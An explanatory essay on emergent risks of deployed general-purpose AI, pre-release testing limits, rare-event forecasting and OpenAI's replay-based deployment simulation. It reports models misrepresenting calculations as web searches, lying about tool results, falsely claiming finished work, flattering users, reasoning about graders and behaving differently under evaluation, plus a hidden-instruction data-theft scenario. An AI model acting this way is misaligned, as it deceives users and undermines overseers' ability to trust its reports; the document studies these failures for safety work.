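# Governing risks from general-purpose AI that appear only in use

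## General-purpose models and the risks that appear only in use

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and its maker has not tied it to any one purpose. The best-known examples are large language models, which generate text in response to text; many also write code, interpret photographs or operate a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such models with software specialised for one function or domain, a category that would include spam filters and chess programs. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is based on the same idea. The model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be something that other companies can build into their own systems.

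Developers make these models in stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model, and over weeks or months its internal numbers, called weights, come to encode patterns in that material. In post-training, they refine the model by training it on worked examples and rewarding the outputs they want. Developers never have to list the model's purposes, and they learn much of what it can do by trying it.

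### Models, systems and the companies behind them

People usually use a model through an AI system, which consists of the model and everything the provider has put around it. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The European Commission counts even the interface as a component, so a model with only a chat window is already a system.

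The distinction between model and system matters because a provider can change the system substantially without changing the model's weights. It can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation and that users normally do not see. It can tighten or loosen the filters that block certain inputs and outputs. It can connect tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, or turn on a memory that carries facts about a user between conversations. If several models are offered under one name, it can also change the routing, the rules that decide which model answers a given question.

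OpenAI's "dots" gained new abilities within months of their launch in September 2026. Dots are agents inside ChatGPT that run continuously and act without a prompt from the user. By early December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI had added the ability to sign in to websites with the user's permission and to pay for purchases, with the user confirming each payment. Dots could do neither at launch, so an examination at that time would not have covered these abilities.

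Two kinds of organisation carry most of the responsibility. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it to others under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a provider's model or system in its own work or services. (The AI Act is a little stricter about the second term. Under the Act, a company that builds its own application on somebody else's model is a "downstream provider", and a person using a chatbot privately is not a deployer at all.)

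The chain can be short or long. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that OpenAI develops its models, hosts them and runs ChatGPT on them. Mistral developed a model that Microsoft hosts on its own servers for application developers, and Duolingo sells a language-learning product that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each company in the chain sees something different. The host processes the usage data, but its business customers expect it to respect their privacy. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can run the model privately, and then nobody has an overview of its use.

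The organisation that knows a model best is often not the one that knows how it is used. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that developers often have no information about how a system may be used, and that deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks different from those the developer had in mind. A hospital that buys a writing assistant knows its patients and staff but knows little about how the assistant behaves after forty exchanges, while the company that trained the model knows more about that behaviour but little about the hospital's patients and staff.

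### What makes a risk emergent

In governing a system in use, an emergent risk is one that appears, or can first be measured, only once people are using the system. Machine-learning researchers use a similar term, emergent capabilities, for things a larger model can do that smaller models of the same kind could not. A laboratory can in principle discover these by testing the finished model before release, whereas an emergent risk need not involve any new ability. Bengio and colleagues use "emerging risks" to mean risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Providers can and do test for several of those before release. NIST is closer to the meaning used here when it warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real-world settings, and that a risk may remain latent for a time and grow as a system evolves.

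Emergent risks have three sources, and the simplest is scale. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a provider that checks a million conversations before release has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. With one conversation per user each week, the failure would then happen about 120 times a week, or over 6,000 times a year. How much this matters depends on the failure. Spoiling 120 dinners a week would do little harm, but encouraging 120 people in a suicidal crisis to act on it would be a disaster.

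Changes to the model or the system around it are another source of these risks. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) observes that a system's performance may shift when someone uses it in a new context or connects it to another tool, such as a web browser or a calculator. A model that gives slightly careless advice about money could do more harm once it has access to the user's bank account, even if its weights are unchanged. Testers before release can examine only the combination of parts that exists at the time, and the provider may keep changing that combination for years.

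Users change too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) treats this as a standing problem for forecasting, because every release alters what people type, especially once they learn what the new model can do. Their habits and trust also shift. Someone who starts by asking a chatbot to polish cover letters may, three months later, ask it whether to leave a marriage, even if the provider has changed nothing. Test questions drawn from the cover-letter period would not cover the marriage question, still less the effect of three months of agreeable answers on the person's willingness to ask anybody else.

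These sources reinforce one another. For example, a provider might add memory, users might then confide more because the system remembers them, and with a billion users, even an unusual way of confiding would involve many people. This makes it hard to tell afterwards which of the three caused a harm.

### Unimagined, unmeasured and uncounted harms

The term "unknown risk" covers quite different ways a provider can be ignorant of a harm, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

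Some harms are *unimagined*, meaning that nobody thought of them in advance. OpenAI's researchers found an example in GPT-5.1, which they called "calculator hacking". When a user asked for a sum, the model typed it into its web-browsing tool, used the tool as a calculator, and presented this as a search. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers identified in the ChatGPT traffic they analysed. It does little harm to any one user, but a provider cannot write a test for a behaviour it has not thought of, and the next one may do more harm.

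Other harms are *unmeasured*, meaning that someone has foreseen them, perhaps long ago, but no one has a working test for them. For example, a student who lets a chatbot plan every essay may find by summer that she can no longer plan one herself. A teacher could predict this, but a tester who grades answers one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each plan is good. Measuring the loss would require following students for months.

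Finally, a harm can be *uncounted*, which means that testers have measured it without learning how often it will happen in real use. Suppose testers know that a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a shop in response to eight out of a hundred deliberately awkward questions. They still cannot tell how many customers it will mislead, because they do not know how many will ask awkward questions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations offer limited evidence about how often bad behaviour will occur after release, partly because their prompts cover too little and do not resemble ordinary use. OpenAI similarly says that providers often choose test prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts help to show whether a model breaks under stress, but not how often it will fail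 in ordinary use.

A harm can move from one condition to the next. Nobody had imagined calculator hacking until someone noticed it; researchers could then describe it, search for it and estimate its frequency. The labels also depend on whose knowledge is being considered. University psychologists may have measured a harm for which a provider has no test, and a provider may have counted something in its private logs that outsiders can only guess at. The distinction helps in checking proposed remedies. Better statistics about real use will help greatly with uncounted harms, but not with a harm that nobody has thought to look for. Searching individual conversations will do little for the student, whose trouble does not show in any one of them.

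### Why ordinary risk assessment fits badly

Assessing risk before sale is routine for a product with a fixed purpose, such as a circular saw. *Annex I* of the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive requires the manufacturer to determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then to identify the hazards it can generate. The 2023 regulation that replaces the directive keeps this pairing of intended use and foreseeable misuse. The saw is for cutting wood, but somebody will predictably try it on metal or take off the guard. The manufacturer then estimates how likely and how severe each injury is, compares the result with a level of risk that it or a regulator has decided to accept, and redesigns the saw until the risk falls below that level. Mature industries can express the accepted level as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*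 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Every later step depends on the first, identifying intended uses and foreseeable misuses, and that step is difficult for general-purpose AI. A chatbot has no single purpose comparable to cutting wood. Its provider can name some intended uses, but the list of foreseeable misuses has no obvious end, and what the system does in any of them depends on the user's wording, the connected tools and the product a deployer has built around it. Engineers have methodical techniques for finding hazards, such as asking what happens if each parameter of a process is higher or lower than the design intends. Ziosi and colleagues note that such methods were developed for bounded, deterministic systems.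 They are hard to apply to an open-ended conversation because it is hard to say what the design intended.

Estimates of likelihood are also less reliable, because many consequential harms emerge only after other companies have built the model into applications and released them widely. Developers of the most advanced models have mostly responded by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the circumstances that decide whether it occurs. The objection seems right for harms that appear only in use, since the model's ability is often the same before release as it is after the harm.

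Medicines are a better comparison than saws. As Stein and colleagues describe, the US Food and Drug Administration keeps tracking a drug's effects across the population after approval, and it can add a warning label or take the drug off the market. The regulator assumes that trials will miss things. But the comparison understates the difficulty of governing AI, because developers can change a model after release, while a drug's ingredients stay the same.

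### The means of governing such risks

Different tools are available at different stages of a system's life. Before release, a provider can replay recent conversations with the new model in place of the old one and forecast how often known kinds of bad behaviour will occur. This mainly helps with harms that are known but have not been counted. Providers and deployers can also set boundaries of intended use, which are the uses, users and conditions for which an organisation has approved a system. These boundaries give a general-purpose system some of the defined purpose that a tool such as a saw has.

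After release, drift detection compares a system with its own past to see whether its behaviour, how people use it or how much they rely on it has shifted. A record of changes to the system then allows an investigator to connect a harm to the exact version and alteration that produced it. Neither is enough for harms that no one has listed, so the provider also has to search real use without deciding in advance what to look for. Rao, Keller and colleagues, in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, give the tracking of unforeseen outputs as one of the main reasons to monitor systems after release, since most earlier evaluation takes place in controlled settings.

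All of this evidence goes to internal review, where an organisation decides whether a model, a change or a use may go ahead, continue or be withdrawn. Reviewers can get it wrong, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and had to withdraw it within days.

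## Why testing before release misses some harms

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model or system before its release, such as a fixed list of prompts, a team of people trying to provoke bad behaviour, or a trial with a few thousand volunteers. Testers examine a sample of conversations and draw conclusions about future ones. How reliable these conclusions are depends on how many conversations the testers examine and how closely they resemble the future ones.

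### A space that nobody can list

Nobody can list everything that people might ask a chatbot. A thousand common words allow $10^{60}$ different twenty-word messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any list a tester could make. Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

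Testers cannot try every use of a chatbot, but a thousand conversations chosen at random from real use would tell them a good deal about it. Before release, there is no real use of the new system to sample, so testers write prompts themselves or borrow them from people's use of earlier models. These prompts tend to cover common uses well and less common ones thinly, though the less common ones together make up a large share of use. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports OpenAI figures that sort work-related messages into 165 activities. Across 74 countries, the ten most common activities made up 56.0% of these messages on average in early 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. A test suite limited to those ten would have left out nearly half of the messages, and that share was growing.

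A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request many times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five openly available models with safety training, without trying to trick them. When they took only the most predictable answer to each request, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For the most resistant model, Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

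Another model graded all these answers, and its mistakes also add up over repeated answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, it would flag about 18% of the requests at least once after 10,000 answers to each. That could account for the whole rise in Olmo's figure, but not for Llama's unless the grader made far more mistakes on Llama. The size of the effect is uncertain for the safest models, but asking each question once clearly misses many harmful answers.

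### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers run $n$ conversations and none of them fails. If every conversation has the same probability $p$ of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The testers can ask how large $p$ could be before a clean result became surprising, say less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

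For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so after $n$ trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A test that finds no failures in a million conversations can't rule out a rate of three failures per million. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users held one conversation a week, that rate would produce 3,600 failures a week. The number of possible failures also grows with the number of users. Kantrowitz reported in *OpenAI* that ChatGPT grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days, so the same rate would have produced 3,000 failures a week two months earlier, with the same model.

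Assuming one conversation per user per week is cautious. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about 2.5 billion messages a day from some 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, or roughly 25 messages per user per week. If the testers had checked a million single messages, and users still sent about 25 each per week, the test results would allow for up to 90,000 failures a week.

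These numbers are ceilings. The true number of failures may be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from a number at the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling to one failure a week would take 3.6 billion clean conversations, or three weeks of use by everyone at one conversation per person per week. Releasing the system to 1% of users first would give 12 million conversations in a week and, if all were clean, a ceiling of 300 failures a week at full scale. That is an improvement, but it exposes 12 million people to the system.

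The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the ceiling doubles. Testers can lower the ceiling by sampling selectively. If all the danger lay in one conversation in a thousand, and the testers knew which kind, a million test conversations of that kind without a failure would cut the ceiling from 3,600 a week to about four. Testers therefore have good reason to concentrate on known dangers such as requests for weapons, but this does not help when nobody knows which kinds of conversation are dangerous. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as likely that events unobserved in development will become prominent once the public uses a model.

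### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to learn more from tests that found no failures by measuring each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly drawn answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Most testers record only whether a prompt failed, and usually it did not. The elicitation probability is informative even for a prompt that has never failed, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure is much more worrying than a one-in-a-billion chance.

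In most of their experiments, the researchers chose one specific harmful sentence and computed its probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, which takes a single run per prompt. In a smaller experiment, they drew 100 or 500 answers per prompt and counted those containing a key piece of dangerous information.

To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out values crowded near zero. They then plot each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that under fairly general conditions the upper end of such a plot takes one of three forms. They assume the Gumbel form, in which the upper end is close to a straight line. They fit a line to the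 ten highest scores and extend it to prompts rarer than any in the test.

Suppose that in a test of a thousand prompts, the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$ and the worst in a thousand has $10^{-2}$. The exponent has halved while the number of prompts grew tenfold, and a straight line on this plot means that it keeps halving with each further tenfold increase. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of $10^{-1}$, or one in ten, and the worst in 100,000 about one in three. Yet testers who tried each of the thousand prompts once would most likely have seen no failures.

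To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, made forecasts from subsets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and compared them with the rest. When the target was the worst single prompt, the simulated deployments held 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings for the worst prompt. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low, which is the worse error for a safety test, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

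The longest extrapolation they tried was about a thousandfold. Going from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones would be a millionfold, which they argue needs "only slightly more extrapolation" on their plot. That seems optimistic, because the method assumes that the upper end of the plot stays straight and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out worst. Both assumptions become harder to trust as the extrapolation gets longer.

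In one experiment in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), 0.32% of prompts were of a kind unusually effective at eliciting harm. A test of 44 prompts would usually contain none of these, while a deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one. A forecast extrapolated from the test would then reflect only the ordinary prompts and come out too low. The researchers also tested forecasts on real prompts labelled "toxic" in a public collection of chatbot conversations, scoring each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they picked to show a large miss, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and the forecast was about sixty times too low. An offensive first word is a minor harm, but any real release would require extrapolating much further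 than this.

As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum trained small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so that the same straight-line forecast would fit them better. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model has to guard a password, and by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts, where they altered the model as little as possible. They warn that a model trained this way might lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They looked for this in thousands of sampled replies and did not find it.

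Other researchers have found ways to make these measurements with less computation. Angell and colleagues draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it. They estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for an unsafe version by repeatedly shifting computation to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring estimators that can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently, since underestimates can be more dangerous.

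All of these methods need a description of the failure to measure, so they would not have found GPT-5.1's calculator hacking.

### Release changes what people do

Testers usually assume that people will use a new system much as they used the old one. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyzed what happens when this assumption fails. In one of their examples, a bank estimates an applicant's risk of default and charges more interest if the estimate is high. The higher interest then makes the predicted default more likely.

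In their notation, $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of data $\mathcal{D}$, meaning a fixed pattern of which cases turn up and how often. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that arises once model $\theta$ is in use. What matters after release is the performative risk,

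$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

which is the average loss $\ell$, or badness of outcome, of model $\theta$ on the data $Z$ that $\theta$ itself gives rise to. A test before release measures something else. It scores the new model, $\theta_{\text{new}}$, on $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})$. The model that does best on yesterday's data need not do best on the data that follow its own release.

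Perdomo and colleagues call a model *stable* if it is the best available for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data would give the same model. For example, suppose 70% of a group of the bank's applicants would default at the normal interest rate, and each percentage point by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50% adds a fifth of a point to the default rate.

- The bank predicts 70%, and 74% default, so it should change its prediction.
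- The bank predicts 75%, and 75% default, so the prediction is stable.

Retraining moves the bank to the stable prediction in steps, from 70% to 74% to 74.8% and so on. But the bank would have a lower squared error, the usual measure, if it predicted about 83%, even though only about 77% of applicants would then default. The exaggerated prediction pushes more applicants into default, and outcomes that are nearer to certain are easier to predict. A model's score can therefore improve after release because the model has picked up how people behave or because it has changed how they behave. *Performative Prediction*, a later review (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), calls these mechanisms learning and steering. The score alone does not show which one caused the improvement.

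The theory applies only partly to chatbots. It assumes that releasing the same model twice would produce the same data, which is not true when people remember their last conversation. It guarantees that repeated retraining will settle down only if the loss is well behaved and the data change only mildly when the model changes. It is hard to see how a provider could check either condition for a billion users. The difference between the data a provider has and the data it needs still matters for chatbots. Replaying last month's conversations through a new model gives the provider realistic prompts, but people wrote those prompts for the old model.

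The size of the difference in practice is less clear. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. According to Search Engine Journal, writing help fell from 34.1% of messages in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026. Some of these changes must come from new users and new features, and the figures do not separate their effects from those of people adapting to a particular model.

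The effect is clearest among people who want to misuse a system, since they can study its weaknesses only once they have access to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts such adversarial attacks as a case of the same effect. A safety filter that stops every known trick on the day of release may miss many new ones a month later, even if nobody has changed the filter.

### Harmless changes that combine

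Even a provider that tested every change thoroughly could miss a harm that needs several changes at once. For example, an assistant might gain the ability to remember private facts, then to read documents that other people share with the user, and then to send messages. Each ability is harmless by itself. With all three, a stranger can share a document containing a hidden instruction to send the user's private facts to the stranger's address. If any one were missing, there would be no private facts to take, no way for the stranger to give the instruction, or no way to send the facts out.

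The number of feature combinations grows quickly. Twenty features that a provider can switch on or off give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million possible settings. Testers can reasonably check all the pairs, and probably should, but that would miss harms that depend on three or more settings, as with the stranger's document. Other combinations are outside the provider's control. Stein and Dunlop give the interaction of two AI systems as an example of something nobody can anticipate, and the two systems may belong to different companies.

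Small changes can also add up without interacting. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 1% of conversations and the provider tests each update on 10,000 conversations. An update that raises the rate to 1.1% will usually pass, because chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such tests by about 0.14 percentage points. Ten updates that each add 0.1 points could all pass and together double the rate to 2%. This is a flaw in the test design, which the provider could fix by comparing each version with the original instead of its predecessor. OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, made a GPT-4o update flatter users.

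### Collingridge's dilemma

If tests miss a harm before release, correcting it later may also be difficult. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are obvious, other technologies and habits have developed around it, and change is slow and expensive. He cited a British Royal Commission on motor cars early in the twentieth century, whose members regarded the dust from untarred roads as the most serious problem. They could see the dust, but nobody could then have predicted the later harms with enough confidence to restrict cars because of them.

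One half of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is widely used, is less of a problem for general-purpose AI than it was for cars. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot, because copies remain on other people's machines. Replacing a model also does not undo the changes its use has already caused. A company may have stopped hiring junior staff, or a person may have come to prefer the chatbot to a friend. These habits can form quickly. ChatGPT's audience grew by 200 million people in two months in 2026, and growth that fast leaves little time when a system has enough users to reveal its effects but few enough that it is still easy to change.

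Collingridge thought people should prefer decisions that are easy to reverse and work to notice mistakes early, rather than try to forecast better. That advice suits software better than roads, but it depends on someone watching for mistakes.

### Harms that somebody did foresee

The limits of testing could serve as an excuse, because a company whose product has hurt people has an incentive to call the harm unforeseeable. Often the harm had been described in print before the product existed. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models* (2021), about a year before ChatGPT's launch, that people might treat humanlike systems as human and rely on them too much. Ziosi and colleagues point to a growing number of such catalogues, including some specific to chatbots and mental health, but find that most organisations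 do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. On this view, harms described as "emergent" are often harms that developers did not test for.

Most of the serious harms that people have reported from chatbots are of a kind that someone had already described, though calculator hacking is an exception.

Testing can miss even harms that researchers foresaw. Weidinger and colleagues discussed 21 risks, and a provider reading the list in 2021 could not have told which would matter most or how often they would occur. A long enough list will include almost anything that later goes wrong, along with much that never does, and people can easily remember only the entries that came true. Some foreseen harms, such as students losing the ability to plan essays, also take longer to appear than any test lasts.

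The objection is strongest on responsibility. Whether a provider can fairly plead ignorance of a harm depends on whether anyone had described it, whether a test existed that the provider could have run in the time available, and whether that test would have revealed anything at a size the provider could afford. A test of 10,000 representative conversations will almost certainly include a failure that occurs once in a thousand, but almost certainly not one that occurs once in ten million. A provider that did not run such a test has no excuse for missing the more frequent failure.

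After a harm occurs, outsiders can rarely check whether the provider had considered it before release. Providers could make this possible by recording, before each release, which harms they expect but have not tested for, and why. They have little interest in doing so, perhaps because such a record would be uncomfortable to publish and could be expensive in court.

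## Predicting a model's behaviour by replaying past conversations

A provider about to release a new model already has a large sample of real use in the conversations people had with the old one. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that uses these conversations to forecast the new model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues cut old ChatGPT conversations short at a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often the reply showed a defined kind of bad behaviour. The count predicts how often that behaviour will occur in real use, so OpenAI can check the prediction a few weeks after release, which is not possible with most safety scores.

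### How the replay works

Call the new model X and the model already in use Y. The procedure has five steps.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that imitates the live product.
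3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. The researchers add what the audit finds to their list of categories, fix a grading instruction for each category, and have another model count the replies that fall into it. The counts are the forecast, and the company can use them in deciding whether to release X.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecast.

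Let $D_Y$ be the distribution of prefixes from conversations with Y. For a category of misbehaviour $c$, the forecast is

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \Pr_{h \sim D_Y}\big(\text{the reply of } X \text{ to prefix } h \text{ falls into } c\big),$$

and the researchers want it to match $r_c(X)$, the share of X's replies that fall into $c$ once X is in use. The arrow runs from the model that writes the reply to the model whose conversations supply the prefixes. So $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers people who were talking to GPT-5.2.

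Because X writes the replies, the audit can find faults that never appeared in the old conversations. When Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it detected calculator hacking, in which the model passed off sums as searches. They already knew about that behaviour and it was fairly common, so this is only one success on an easy case. After GPT-5.4's release they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misaligned conduct. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. If that assumption is right, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any new kind more frequent than about one reply in 35,000.

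### The trial on four releases

The trial covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, four successive models. These versions write out a chain of thought before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content or help with violence, and nine concerned misaligned conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned or falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply.

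They compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's standard test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved and covers nine of the content categories. The second was that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were true predictions. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses, scoring rules and forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. On 20 April, after the release, they registered new forecasts from an improved version of the pipeline. None of them looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to them, but OpenAI did not have the new forecasts when it released the model.

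Replay did well at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. In the nine content categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay got the direction right for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts, the standard test, for seven. Three of the standard test's six misses were in extremism, where the old and new models had both passed every test prompt, so the test could not rank them. Without extremism, replay's lead narrows to nine out of ten against seven out of ten.

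Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The categories range from about one case per 100,000 replies to more than 300, which makes the correlation less impressive, since last year's rates would probably correlate strongly with the observed rates too.

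The researchers had predicted that replay would beat the assumption of no change, and the GPT-5.4 data did not support this. They scored each forecast $p$ against the $K$ bad replies found among $N$ by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big),$$

which is low when the forecast makes the observed count unsurprising. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but worse on average ($p = 0.66$, nowhere near significance). The average depends heavily on a few categories, because the formula punishes a forecast most when a common fault turns out far more common than predicted. The table gives some of the largest successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies, from Williams and colleagues.

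| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the best evidence for the method. The rate tripled, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly, whereas a forecast based on the old rate would have been far too low.

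Many other rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so assuming no change was hard to beat for those categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight. Among the other nine, it came closer in three. Grouping the categories this way favours replay, because the old rate is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category of the first group. A provider also cannot know before release which group a category will fall into. It is probably sensible to take a large predicted change seriously and ignore a small one.

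The verdict also depended on correcting a typing error. The registered file gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Before the researchers corrected this, replay was slightly but not significantly ahead on average. They also corrected a mistake that had weakened Challenging Prompts. Replay still beat that test in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$), but they do not treat this as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the correction.

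### The worst miss

For calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that assumed no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The people and the model are then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference must come from the replay itself or from chance. This allows them to split the total error in two:

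$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}.$$

The first factor on the right measures how far the replay environment departs from the live product. The second measures the effect of taking the prefixes from users of the older model. The two errors can partly cancel, so a small total error does not prove that both are small.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that they had generated replies through different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking takes place inside a browser tool, so a replay that handled tools differently could plausibly suppress it. This diagnosis is more hopeful than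 a change in what users typed, because engineers can fix an environment.

### Recognising a test

Models increasingly recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may behave better in them than with real users. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness by giving complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The model classified 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests. For six groups of traditional evaluations, covering scheming, cheating, programming and mathematics, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The model's reasoning mostly mentioned obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with school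 assignments.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while answering, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for unprompted signs of such thinking. The model mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of the tests for scheming. Reasoning about graders or oversight, which the researchers call metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, compared with 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the tests for cheating.

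None of the evaluations in this comparison used real deployment data. The comparison left out Challenging Prompts, which does use such data, and OpenAI says its tests drawn from real traffic do not have this problem. The benefit therefore comes from using real prompts, and a provider could get much of it without simulating a whole release.

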